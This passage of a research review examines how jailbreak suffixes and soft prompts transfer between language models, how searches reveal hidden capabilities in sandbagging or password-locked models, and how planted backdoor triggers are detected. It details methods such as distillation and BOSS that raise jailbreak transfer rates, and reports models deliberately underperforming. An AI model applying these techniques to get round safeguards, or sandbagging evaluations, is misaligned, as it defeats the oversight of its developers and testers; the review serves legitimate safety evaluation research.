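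Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in later fine-tuning. The internal vectors of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. The attacks varied a lot between random seeds even on their source models, which makes the negative results somewhat weaker evidence.

Adversarial text has transferred between vision-language models better than adversarial images have. Gupta and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on two such models at a time and tested them on 14 others, using text alone. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. There was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model. Two earlier studies had found that adversarial images don't transfer between vision-language models. Gupta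 and colleagues attribute this failure to differences in the component that converts an image into vectors for the language model. A zeroth-order search for an adversarial image, as in *Zer0-Jack*, would therefore probably have to be repeated for each target model.

The suffixes and the soft prompts both came from gradient-based searches, so using gradients can't be what stopped the soft prompts from transferring.

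### Similar models share more jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the shared-representation explanation on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten answers to each input from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. They define a jailbreak's strength as the average of the ten scores and its success as the highest score. For example, an input that draws one fully harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1.

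The measure of similarity between two models uses 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it finds the 100 others with the closest internal vectors in each model, then computes how much the two lists overlap. Unlike a direct comparison of coordinates, this measure doesn't change when the vectors are rotated.

They then asked how well an input's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). They measured this as the probability that a random input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random input that failed on the target. Guessing would give 0.5. Predictions were better between more similar models, and this relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. No highly similar pair had poor predictions, but some dissimilar pairs had good ones, so similarity may be enough for transfer but doesn't seem necessary.

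This correlation could have other explanations, since similar models often share a developer and training data. Angell and colleagues therefore increased similarity experimentally by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained the source on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the source's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests, and never used the target's answers to harmful requests.

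Similarity between the source and target models rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the others. Jailbreaks that were strong on the source model then succeeded more often on the target, whether they came from the fixed set or were new GCG suffixes optimized on the distilled source.

The experiment is good evidence that imitating a target makes a model a better source, even when the imitation covers only harmless answers. It is weaker evidence that internal similarity is the cause. Distillation also teaches the source how the target words its answers, and the new GCG suffixes were optimized to elicit answers written by the distilled source. Those answers should be more natural for the target, which would help the suffixes transfer even without greater internal similarity. The transfer rates also didn't follow the similarity curves closely during training. Angell and colleagues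 suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

Their result does support an earlier guess about GCG. Zou and colleagues suspected that suffixes found on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5 and so rarely on Claude 2 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT.

### What a transferable suffix does inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). On each of four open models, they generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests to the same model, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

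Their main measurement uses the refusal direction $v$, which is the difference between a model's average internal vector for harmful requests and its average for harmless ones. Earlier work had found that adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it suppresses refusals. Ball and colleagues define the push of a suffix as how far it moves the model's internal vector $a$ away from refusal:

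$$\Delta=a_{\text{request}}\cdot v-a_{\text{request+suffix}}\cdot v$$

A push one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B, and by 21 to 37 on the other three models when their other measurements were average. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5 percent of the variation, so a suffix doesn't seem to depend much on the topic of the request it came from. Some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others.

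The push could be a result of success, since a model that is about to comply will probably show less refusal internally. To test whether the push helps cause success, Ball and colleagues added a reward for it to GCG's loss. On Llama 3.2, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations at the best of six settings, and fell below 552 when the reward was too large. The effect is real but small, and since all the tests used one model, it concerns universality, not transfer to other models.

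Ball and colleagues had much less data on transfer between models, with 9,900 combinations in each direction between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes from Llama worked on Qwen far more often than the reverse. A larger push was again associated with success for transfer from Llama to Qwen. Transfer from Qwen to Llama succeeded too few times to analyze.

Similarity between two models can't explain this asymmetry, because similarity is the same in both directions. The likelier explanation is that Qwen was easier to attack in general. Angell and colleagues' analysis would not have detected such an asymmetry, because it averaged the two directions. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) also found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models. Models whose safety training used comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak,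 even when the search ran directly on them. When an input fails on such a model, the failure is better evidence of the model's defenses than of the input being specific to its source model.

### Replaying evolved prompts

*ToxSearch* used a gradient-free search to evolve readable questions on Llama 3.1 8B. Shelar and Desell then asked six other models each of the 437 best questions once. The table shows the average toxicity of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of answers they classified as refusals.

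| Model | Average toxicity | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (source) | 0.342 | 5.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.240 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.208 | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.193 | 25.6% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.189 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.189 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.158 | 43.9% |

Toxicity fell by 30 to 54 percent, but the loss from transfer may be smaller. Shelar and Desell selected the prompts for their high scores on the source model, and each score came from one randomly sampled answer. Some prompts were selected because that answer happened to be unusually toxic, and they would score lower if the source answered them again. If the source averaged 0.25 on a second run, for example, the loss on Qwen would be almost zero. Rerunning the prompts on the source as well would correct for this.

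The paper concludes that transfer was strongest within the Llama family, but in its own results the two most toxic targets came from other families and Llama 3.2 3B was the least toxic of all. That model's high refusal rate suggests that safety training mattered more than model family.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the evolved prompts contain a strategy or are just nastier questions. Asking each target the original questions would measure how much toxicity the evolution added.

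### Whether avoiding gradients helps

Avoiding gradients can improve transfer only if it leads the search to different suffixes, for example by stopping it at a higher loss or allowing it to use source models with different tokenizers. The target model receives only the finished text, so a given suffix transfers equally well whether random search or GCG found it. A search that uses only the source model's scores can still overfit to that model, because the scores depend on its weights, as gradients do.

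Gradient-based methods can also improve transfer. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOSS, which replaces one 500-step GCG run with ten 30-step runs. BOSS then continues four of the resulting suffixes for 50 steps each, bringing the total to 500 steps, and selects one final suffix from all 14 results. It chooses suffixes using only the source model, based on how many of the 20 training requests have a low loss, the average loss, and the average loss on the harder half of the requests.

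With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source, the average success rate on seven other models rose from 52.5 to 69.7 percent. Most of the gain came from using the new criteria to choose the final suffix. Using them only for that choice gave 66.6 percent, while using them only to decide which suffixes to continue gave 57.0 percent. The success rate rose from 43 to 81 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only from 6 to 7 percent on Gemma-7B.

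These rates reflect both the suffix and Xiao and colleagues' template, which tells the model how to begin its answer. Their main results don't include a baseline that uses the template without a suffix. The comparison between the two versions of GCG is still fair because both used the template. A second set of results, with Yi-1.5-9B as the source, shows a similar gain but deserves less weight, because a note under the table describes its standard deviations as placeholders. Transfer was again asymmetric, with plain GCG succeeding on 50 percent of requests when suffixes found on Llama 2 were used on Yi, and on 6.5 percent in the other direction.

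The table compares experiments that bear on what makes inputs transfer.

| Comparison | Factor of interest | What else differed | Success on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS and GCG | Gradient | Loss, judge filter, number of attempts, source models | Clearly higher for RAILS on two of three closed models |
| BOSS and GCG | How the search spends its steps and picks a suffix | Nothing major | 52.5% to 69.7% on average |
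| Sabbaghi and colleagues, one source or three | Variety of source models | Nothing major | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 10–18% to 36%; GPT-4o: 78–94% to 86% |
| Zou and colleagues, Vicuna alone or with Guanaco | Variety of source models | Best of two suffixes against a single one | GPT-3.5: 34% to 47%; GPT-4: 35% to 29% |
| Zou and colleagues, one suffix or three joined together | Length | The joined suffix combines three separate attacks | GPT-3.5: 47% to 80%; GPT-4: 29% to 24% |

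Using several source models helped most on targets that resisted inputs from a single source. On other targets it made little difference or made results slightly worse, perhaps because a prompt that must suit three models fits each less well.

The evidence on how suffix length affects transfer is mixed. Zou and colleagues' joined suffix did worse on GPT-4 because the model more often failed to interpret the input and returned a request for clarification. In the RAILS experiments, short suffixes transferred better than long ones to two closed models. Neither result shows that one length is generally best for transfer.

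None of these comparisons isolates the effect of readability. In a single attempt, Sabbaghi and colleagues' readable prompts from Llama 2 succeeded on 34 percent of requests to GPT-4o, and Zou and colleagues' mostly unreadable suffixes succeeded on 29 to 35 percent of requests to the original GPT-4. The models, requests and judges differed, so the similar rates don't rule out an effect of readability, but they give no sign that readable prompts have a large advantage. Readability is also hard to separate from the choice of source models. Zou and colleagues noticed that suffixes optimized on several models and requests more often contained recognizable instructions, including one to restate the request with an agreeable opening, so a suffix that looks like gibberish can still contain a meaningful instruction.

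Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of PAL with RAL, which replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers, comes closest to testing whether the gradient itself affects transfer. But it measured only how well the two methods did on the models they searched. To test transfer, researchers could run both methods on the same source models, stop them at the same loss and try one suffix from each on new targets.

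## What a found output shows about hidden capability

Suppose a model refuses a technical question or answers it badly, and a search then finds an input that gets a good answer. A tester might conclude that the model could have answered the question all along. The argument has four steps:

1. The model's weights did not change during the search.
2. The search produced a competent output.
3. The input did not contain that competence.
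4. Therefore, the model already had it.

The claim about the weights is true of any fixed model. The claims about the output and the input need checking, and the input claim is harder to establish.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well across a representative set of tasks. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. One good answer isn't enough to meet this definition, since the model must perform well across the whole set of tasks.

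### Harmful answers can be wrong

Most jailbreak results reveal little about competence, because the judges rate how harmful an answer is and don't test whether it is correct. The human labelers in Schwinn and colleagues' study didn't require working instructions either. A model also needs very little knowledge to give an unsafe answer, and even the tiny OPT-125m did so.

The attack success rate therefore mainly measures how often refusals fail. Supporting a claim about capability requires tasks with checkable results, such as writing code that a tester can run or answering factual questions with known answers.

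### How much a suffix can supply

A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most $\log_2 32{,}000\approx 15$ bits of information. A 20-token suffix can therefore carry at most

$$20\log_2 32{,}000\approx 299\text{ bits}\approx 37\text{ bytes}$$

This is about as much as one short line of plain text. To see whether it is enough to supply an answer $y$, compare it with the number of bits needed to pick out that answer, given what the model already predicts after the plain request $q$:

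$$-\log_2 p(y\mid q)$$

If the model has learned the answer but refuses to give it, most of these bits are needed for the opening. A compliant opening with a probability of one in a billion takes 30 bits, which a suffix can supply, and the rest of the answer may then take few more. If the model hasn't learned the subject, every new fact takes more bits. At three bits per token, a plausible figure for ordinary prose, a 500-token answer takes 1,500 bits. Twenty-token suffixes can produce at most $2^{299}$ different answers, so nearly all answers that need 1,500 bits are out of reach.

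The score also limits what information a search can put into the input. If the score is the probability of an agreeable opening, it contains no information about the technical answer beyond what is in the request, so any correct details must come from the model, however large the input is. But if the score measures similarity to a complete target answer, the search can gradually write that answer into the input.

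Some of the answer may come from prompt text that the search didn't create. One of Andriushchenko and colleagues' templates included an example of a harmful answer, and a language model that rewrites prompts might add facts of its own. A tester can check for this by giving the finished prompt to a model known to lack the ability. If that model also answers correctly, the prompt probably supplied the content.

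### Soft prompts can hold whole documents

Twenty soft-prompt vectors of 4,096 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, can hold 1,310,720 bits, or about 164 kilobytes. The usable amount is smaller but still large. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used gradients to optimize one input vector until a fixed model reproduced a chosen text. With one such vector, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens, even from fan fiction published after the model's release. The vector supplied about 4,900 bits, or 7 percent of its theoretical capacity.

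On a smaller model, the capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. If the same holds for Llama 3.1 8B, twenty vectors could supply about 12 kilobytes, more than 300 times the limit for a 20-token suffix. A soft prompt optimized toward a particular technical answer could therefore contain the whole answer.

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted 99 percent of its tokens when given the correct earlier ones. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors were usually in the first two tokens, so the model often went wrong as soon as it had to generate the text on its own. They fixed this by adding one token to the target at a time, and got Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens exactly. But the same vectors made the models moderately worse at multiple-choice questions and almost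 useless at tasks that required writing an answer, so perfect reproduction of a text is not evidence that the model can use the information in it.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many free choices the search makes, so a search over embeddings can also provide good evidence. The table shows the maximum amount of information that different searches can put into an input, assuming 16 bits per number.

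| What the search chooses | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| One of 10,000 randomly altered requests, as in Best-of-N | 13 bits |
| One embedding coordinate out of 4,096 and the size of the change, as in *Embedding Poisoning* | 28 bits |
| A 20-token suffix | 299 bits |
| 500 numbers, as in *Black-Box Tuning* | 8,000 bits (1 kilobyte) |
| Twenty soft-prompt vectors | 1,310,720 bits (164 kilobytes) |

### Testing the limit with real text

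In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for the shortest prompt that makes a model output an exact text. If the prompt is shorter than the text, they conclude the model has memorized the text. Their method starts by running GCG on a five-token prompt, then removes a token after each success and adds five after each failure.

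Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, could produce almost half of a set of famous quotes from prompts shorter than the quotes. The search, which used the gradient-based method GCG, found no shorter prompt for any of 100 strings of random tokens or for news sentences published after the model was trained. Random search did slightly worse than GCG but gave the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on gradients.

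The result for random strings follows from counting alone. Each prompt produces one output, and there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can be produced by a prompt shorter than itself.

The news sentences are a better test, because language models can partly predict them. Kuratov and colleagues' measurements show that Pythia-1.4B needs about five bits of added information per token to reproduce book text. A prompt token can carry more than 15 bits, so in principle it could supply enough for three tokens of prose. The searches found no prompt shorter than its sentence, so either they missed the best prompts or a token carries much less in practice than its theoretical limit. In the second case, the 299-bit limit for a suffix overstates what a suffix can carry in practice.

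Schwarzschild and colleagues set aside prompts such as "count from 1 to 1000", which produce a long text that the model doesn't need to have memorized. These prompts are the most useful ones for studying capability, because the model has to apply a rule that the prompt doesn't spell out.

They also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Attacks that force an agreeable reply but contain no information about the answer drew the correct response to 57 percent of the questions before the unlearning and 50 percent after it. Because the answers were checkable and the search had no access to them, the correct responses are good evidence that the unlearned model still had most of the knowledge.

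### When the search can supply the answer

The information limit is less useful when answers are short. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so a 299-bit suffix could in principle store the answers to 149 four-option questions. If a search keeps changing the prompt until the model answers a single question correctly, that answer is almost no evidence of hidden capability.

Selecting the best-scoring prompt can also raise a score even when nothing has been deliberately stored. Suppose a model guesses on 100 four-option questions, and guesses again for each new prompt. The average score is 25 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The best of 1,000 prompts will score about 39 percent, but the same prompt will score about 25 percent on new questions. A tester should therefore search on one set of questions and report the score on another.

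Testing on new questions doesn't rule out every shortcut. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to do badly on ten-option questions. Llama 3 8B chose option E about half the time. It scored 72 percent when the right answer was at E and 4 percent when it was at A, compared with 38 percent overall under normal instructions. The other two models largely ignored the instruction. A search could exploit this kind of preference if some letters were correct more often than others in a test. Shuffling the options would prevent this.

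Fine-tuning can supply answers in the same way. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), training on a single winning game of tic-tac-toe brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves it had seen.

### Refusing, sandbagging and lacking the ability

A model may fail a task because it refuses, lacks the ability, or is sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability on a test. Sandbagging can result from instructions, training, or the model's own reasoning about the consequences of a high score.

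A search for an agreeable opening can overcome refusal, but it doesn't help against sandbagging, because a sandbagging model may already open agreeably and then answer incorrectly. To overcome sandbagging, the search needs to score answers for correctness, which requires questions with known answers.

Taylor and colleagues provide some evidence that the two problems are separate. In their experiment, one team prepared five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, meaning the first team had trained them to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges.

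The second team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but test performance didn't improve and mostly got worse. Earlier studies had restored locked abilities this way, often with training examples closer to the tests. A suffix that only suppresses refusal would probably also leave Cedar's and Oak's abilities hidden.

A new prompt can improve performance even when a model wasn't sandbagging. The second team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less than two honest models did. The team relied mainly on these results and on reading the answers, and classified only one of the five models correctly. An improvement on held-out questions shows that the model can do better than it did at first, but the first prompt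 may have been poor.

### Models with a known secret

Password-locked models are useful for testing search methods because the tester knows the hidden ability is there. However, neither Taylor and colleagues nor Greenblatt and colleagues ran an automated prompt search on theirs. Greenblatt and colleagues call their models a poor fit for testing jailbreaks because they made no special effort to make the lock resist jailbreaks.

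Finding the password itself could be nearly impossible. Three random tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can form about $2\times10^{15}$ passwords, while a standard GCG run tries 256,000 inputs. If a partly correct password has no effect, the score won't guide the search either. A search may also change the wrong part of the input. Oak's password was the indentation of its tool descriptions, which a suffix search never changes. But a search might not need the password if some other input also unlocks the ability.

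In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One set of models gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was a man or a woman. A separate language model tried to guess each secret from the answers.

The most effective approach was to write the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This revealed the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. It worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

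These openings were written by hand, as were the direct questions and forced openings in an earlier study of secret-word models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). A random local search could look for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply with "My secret is" on its own, which would extend the test to interfaces that don't let users write part of the reply.

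The gender secret is only one bit, so the information limit can't rule out that the prompt supplied it, but comparing models can. If the same prompt gets "female" from a model trained on that secret and "male" from a model trained on the other, the difference must come from the models. A tester could apply this to automated search by optimizing a prompt on models with known secrets, then trying it on models with different secrets.

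### What gradients and fine-tuning recover

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses gradient-trained soft prompts to measure how far a behavior is from what a model does by default. The distance is the smallest number of vectors $n$ that brings the loss $L$ on a task down to a chosen threshold $T$:

$$C=\min\{n : L(n)\le T\}$$

Pythia-410M had a loss of 19.8 on repeating a single token indefinitely. One soft-prompt vector reduced this to 0.16 and four reduced it to 0.0003, so very little added input was needed to elicit the behavior. Soft prompts did not improve the model's prediction of ordinary text, which its original training had already optimized.

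Nordby prefers soft prompts to fine-tuning because changes to the weights may add abilities the model didn't have. But soft prompts can carry a lot of information too. Nordby measures the loss on data not used in training, so the soft prompt can't simply be storing the answers, but training may still have encoded a new rule in its vectors from the many examples. A long soft prompt is therefore weaker evidence of latent capability than a short one.

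Fine-tuning can also be good evidence that a model already had a capability, if it uses very little data. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so the locked model must already have had that ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each demonstration contains so little information.

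In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on one demonstration from the same test fully restored the hidden performance of both locked models. It also raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, compared with only 13 for the password. Some of the gain from training may have been new learning, or the demonstration may have brought out abilities that the password didn't.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each answer. It often worked when the locked model's weak answers were sometimes correct, but it made much less progress on difficult math problems, where those answers were almost never correct. A gradient-free prompt search scored on correctness would have the same problem.

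### Adding noise to the weights

Noise injection is another gradient-free way to look for latent capability, but it changes the weights at random and leaves the input alone. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They expected random changes to damage an honest model's performance but sometimes to disrupt sandbagging before they damaged the underlying ability. The method works like this:

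1. Measure the model's score $b$ on a test.
2. Add normally distributed noise to the weights, increasing its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps.
3. Repeat with five different random seeds, and record the highest score $m$.
4. Compute the improvement ratio $\phi=m/b$.

Adding random noise changes the model's weights, but it is extremely unlikely to add knowledge. Choosing the best of 500 noisy versions adds only about nine bits of information.

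When Tice and colleagues told models to underperform, noise improved the score in all 17 combinations of model and test for which they could calculate statistical significance. Ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.3, compared with at most 1.14 for the same models under normal instructions. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0.

A large ratio doesn't always mean that the model has recovered a lot of ability. Phi-3-medium had a ratio of 10.3 on a set of science questions. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, it must have started below 10 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so if the noise only stopped the model from following the instruction to be wrong and left it guessing, the ratio would still be above 2.5. The low starting score is also a sign of knowledge, because a model that consistently scores below chance must be avoiding the right answers, unless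 many of its replies were unreadable.

Tice and colleagues also gave Mistral Large 30 math problems, with a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well but no instruction to underperform. It solved two thirds of them, while two noisy versions of the model solved all 30. If the original model had an independent two-thirds chance of solving each problem, the best of 500 attempts would solve about 27. Picking the best attempts could therefore explain much of the gain, but probably not two perfect scores. Unlike the original model, the two successful versions didn't mention the note's incentive in their reasoning.

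The method was much less reliable in Taylor and colleagues' tests. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, compared with 1.038 on tasks where models performed normally. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent from task to task, and noise often improved the unlocked models too. Models that the researchers had only told to underperform typically had ratios of about 2. Noise therefore seems to disrupt an instruction in the prompt more easily than a behavior trained into the weights.

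Part of the gap may come from the ratio itself. If a locked model scores 60 percent and could score 75, recovering its hidden ability can't raise the ratio above 1.25. But Cywiński and colleagues also had little success when they added noise to their models' internal activations. The small improvement came mostly from less coherent answers that happened to contain clues.

### What a failed search leaves open

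A successful search can show that a model has an ability, but a failed search can't show that the model lacks it. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model lacks a capability only if no reasonable prompt brings it out, and nobody can try every reasonable prompt. Suppose a tester tries 256,000 random 20-token suffixes and none works. The tester can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one suffix in 85,000 works. But there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, so as many as $10^{85}$ could still work.

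For example, the second team's prompts didn't recover Cedar's hidden performance, but one demonstration did. Similarly, tampering with the unlearned model in Che and colleagues' study recovered knowledge that the input attacks had missed.

Gradients don't remove this limitation, because a gradient shows only which small changes to the current input would help. If the score is flat except near a password, the gradient is close to zero everywhere else. This weakens Nordby's argument that soft prompts are trained with the same kind of gradient as the model, so a model trained by gradient descent can't hide its features from them.

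A failed search is more informative if the tester knows how often the search succeeds when the ability is present. The tester can measure this rate on password-locked models. Suppose the tester initially gives a model a 50 percent chance of having an ability. If the search recovers the ability in 80 percent of locked models, a failure lowers that chance to 17 percent. If the search works on only 10 percent of them, a failure lowers it to 47 percent. These figures hold only if a lock created by training is about as hard to open as whatever might hide a natural ability, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the trained lock may be easier to open.

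## What a found output shows about misalignment

A search that makes a model misbehave proves that the model can do so. Testers usually also want to know whether the model will misbehave in ordinary use and whether something in its training is responsible.

### Vulnerability, propensity and cause

Let $b(x)$ be the probability that a model misbehaves on input $x$, and let $D$ be the distribution of inputs it receives in ordinary use. The model has a vulnerability if at least one input reliably makes it break the rules, so that $\max_x b(x)$ is high. Its propensity is the rate at which it misbehaves on ordinary inputs:

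$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[b(x)]=\sum_x D(x)\,b(x)$$

The cause of a behavior is whatever in training produced it. The cause could be a goal the model acquired or an input that someone trained the model to respond to (a trigger).

Suppose a tester finds a suffix that makes a model recommend ruinous investments. The model has a vulnerability. If it also gives such advice in reply to 2 of 10,000 ordinary questions about savings, it has a propensity to give it. If an otherwise identical model trained without a certain set of examples never gives such advice, those examples are a cause of the behavior.

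A single found input adds only $D(x)\,b(x)$ to the propensity. For a string of random tokens, $D(x)$ is practically zero unless people start copying the string. To show a propensity, the tester has to find inputs that people send, and measure how often they send them and how often the model misbehaves in reply. To show a cause, the tester usually needs a second model for comparison, because the claim is about what would have happened if training had been different. A model can also have a cause without a propensity, for example a planted trigger that nobody types.

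Goals are harder to establish than triggers, because a goal should also explain what the model does in situations the search didn't cover. The tests with known answers use planted triggers and harmful training examples, so they cover an easier version of the problem.

### A competition with planted triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams searched for triggers that the organizers had planted in five copies of Llama 2 7B, a different one in each copy. During safety training, the organizers added the trigger to a harmful request in a quarter of the examples and marked the harmful answer as the better one. The resulting models refused harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request.

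Teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. The organizers added it to each of 2,300 private test questions $q$ and rated the answers with a reward model $r$, a network trained on the same safety data without the triggers. Safer answers get higher ratings. The score of a string $s$ on model $j$ is the average rating,

$$\text{score}_j(s)=\frac{1}{2300}\sum_{q} r\big(q,\;\mathrm{LLM}_j(q\,s)\big)$$

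so the lowest score wins. The ratings have no natural unit, and are easiest to read against the score without any string. The last column of the table gives the winning string's effect as a share of the trigger's effect.

| Model | No string | Planted trigger | Winning team's string | Share of the trigger's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.742 | −12.018 | −6.976 | 66% |
| 2 | 2.504 | −7.135 | −6.972 | 98% |
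| 3 | 1.857 | −5.875 | −5.648 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.180 | −5.184 | −7.089 | 123% |
| 5 | 1.766 | −7.521 | −6.729 | 91% |

The winning team, Andriushchenko and colleagues, used random local search guided by the reward model. With 32,001 tokens to choose from, there are about $3.4\times10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, so they first cut down the vocabulary:

1. For each token, measure the distance between its embedding in the model under test and its embedding in one of the other four models.
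2. List the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances.
3. Do the same with each of the other three models, and keep only the tokens that appear on all four lists.

This works because all five models started from the same weights and trained on mostly the same data. The main difference was the trigger, so its tokens should have moved unusually far. Between 33 and 62 tokens remained for models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1. Sixty-two tokens can form only about 900 million five-token strings.

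The shortlist removed most of the difficulty before the search began. It uses no gradients, but it requires the weights of the model and of several sibling models with different triggers. Rando and colleagues note that a tester is unlikely to have such siblings in practice.

### What a near-equal score implies

On model 2, the winning string scored almost the same as the planted trigger. The two strings share a run of punctuation in the middle but begin and end differently. The model had probably learned to respond to part of the trigger, or to anything resembling it, instead of to the exact string. Winning strings on models 3 and 5 also contained pieces of the triggers.

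A string can score similarly to the trigger without being related to it. On model 4, the runner-up found the exact trigger, which scored −5.184. The winning team used a gradient to choose its string's tokens, none of which were in the trigger, and that string scored almost two points lower. A tester who had both strings and kept the one with the lower score would have discarded the real trigger.

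The opposite problem occurred on model 1, where every team missed a much stronger trigger. They had no reason to suspect this from the scores, because the best string any of them found scored −6.976, about as low as the winning strings on models 2 and 4.

A found string could also be an ordinary jailbreak that would work without any planted trigger. Running each winning string on the other four models would help check this, since they had nearly the same training but different triggers. The published results don't include this test, but they do report the effect of five random strings, which lowered the average score on model 1 from 2.78 to −0.50 and on model 2 only from 2.56 to 2.38. Some of the effect on model 1 therefore required neither the trigger nor a search.

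An earlier contest with a much more specific target had the same problem. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a model with 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 exact output strings. Teams received the output strings and had to recover the triggers for 80 of them, which they mostly tried to do with gradient-based searches. They were much better at finding inputs that produced the right output than at finding the planted triggers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the best teams' strings scored about 0.16 against the real triggers, roughly what randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind would get. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best score of about 0.17 in its own experiments on this challenge, against 0.14 for random guesses, and questions whether this kind of search is suitable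 for auditing models.

These results are less surprising given the number of possible inputs. If only one five-token string in a trillion worked as well as the trigger, there would still be 34 billion such strings, and a search would almost certainly find one of them before the trigger. Looking for unusually strong responses doesn't solve this, because *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) found that some planted triggers affect the output probabilities less than harmless strings do. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that reconstructing a trigger is especially hard when several triggers lead to the same output or when the trigger looks like normal data.

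### Running the same search on the original model

One way to test whether particular training caused an output is to repeat the search on the model from before that training. Africa and Holmes (2026) included this control in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, which tests a method for keeping bad behavior out of fine-tuned models.

Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three open chat models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on answers that included reckless advice about extreme sports or personal finance. During training, a label in the system prompt marked the reckless answers, so that the model would associate recklessness with the label and give sensible advice without it. If the label is an English sentence, any user can bring the recklessness back by typing it. They instead used a new token as the label and deleted it before deployment so that nobody could type it.

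They then ran GCG to see whether some other system prompt would bring the reckless advice back. The search optimized 20 tokens for 250 steps to make a reckless answer more likely and a safe version of the same answer less likely. They ran it separately on the original model, the model with the English label and the model with the hidden token, and tried all three resulting prompts on all three models. A language model judged how dangerous the advice in each answer was and whether a novice might believe it. The table gives each model's highest value under any of the three prompts.

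| Task and model | Danger (0–1), original | Danger (0–1), hidden token | Believable danger, original | Believable danger, English label | Believable danger, hidden token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen | 0.74 | 0.13 | 15% | 22% | 4% |
| Sports, Gemma | 0.94 | 0.75 | 5% | 78% | 71% |
| Sports, OLMo | 0.94 | 0.98 | 16% | 75% | 42% |
| Finance, Qwen | 0.23 | 0.11 | 4% | 69% | 6% |
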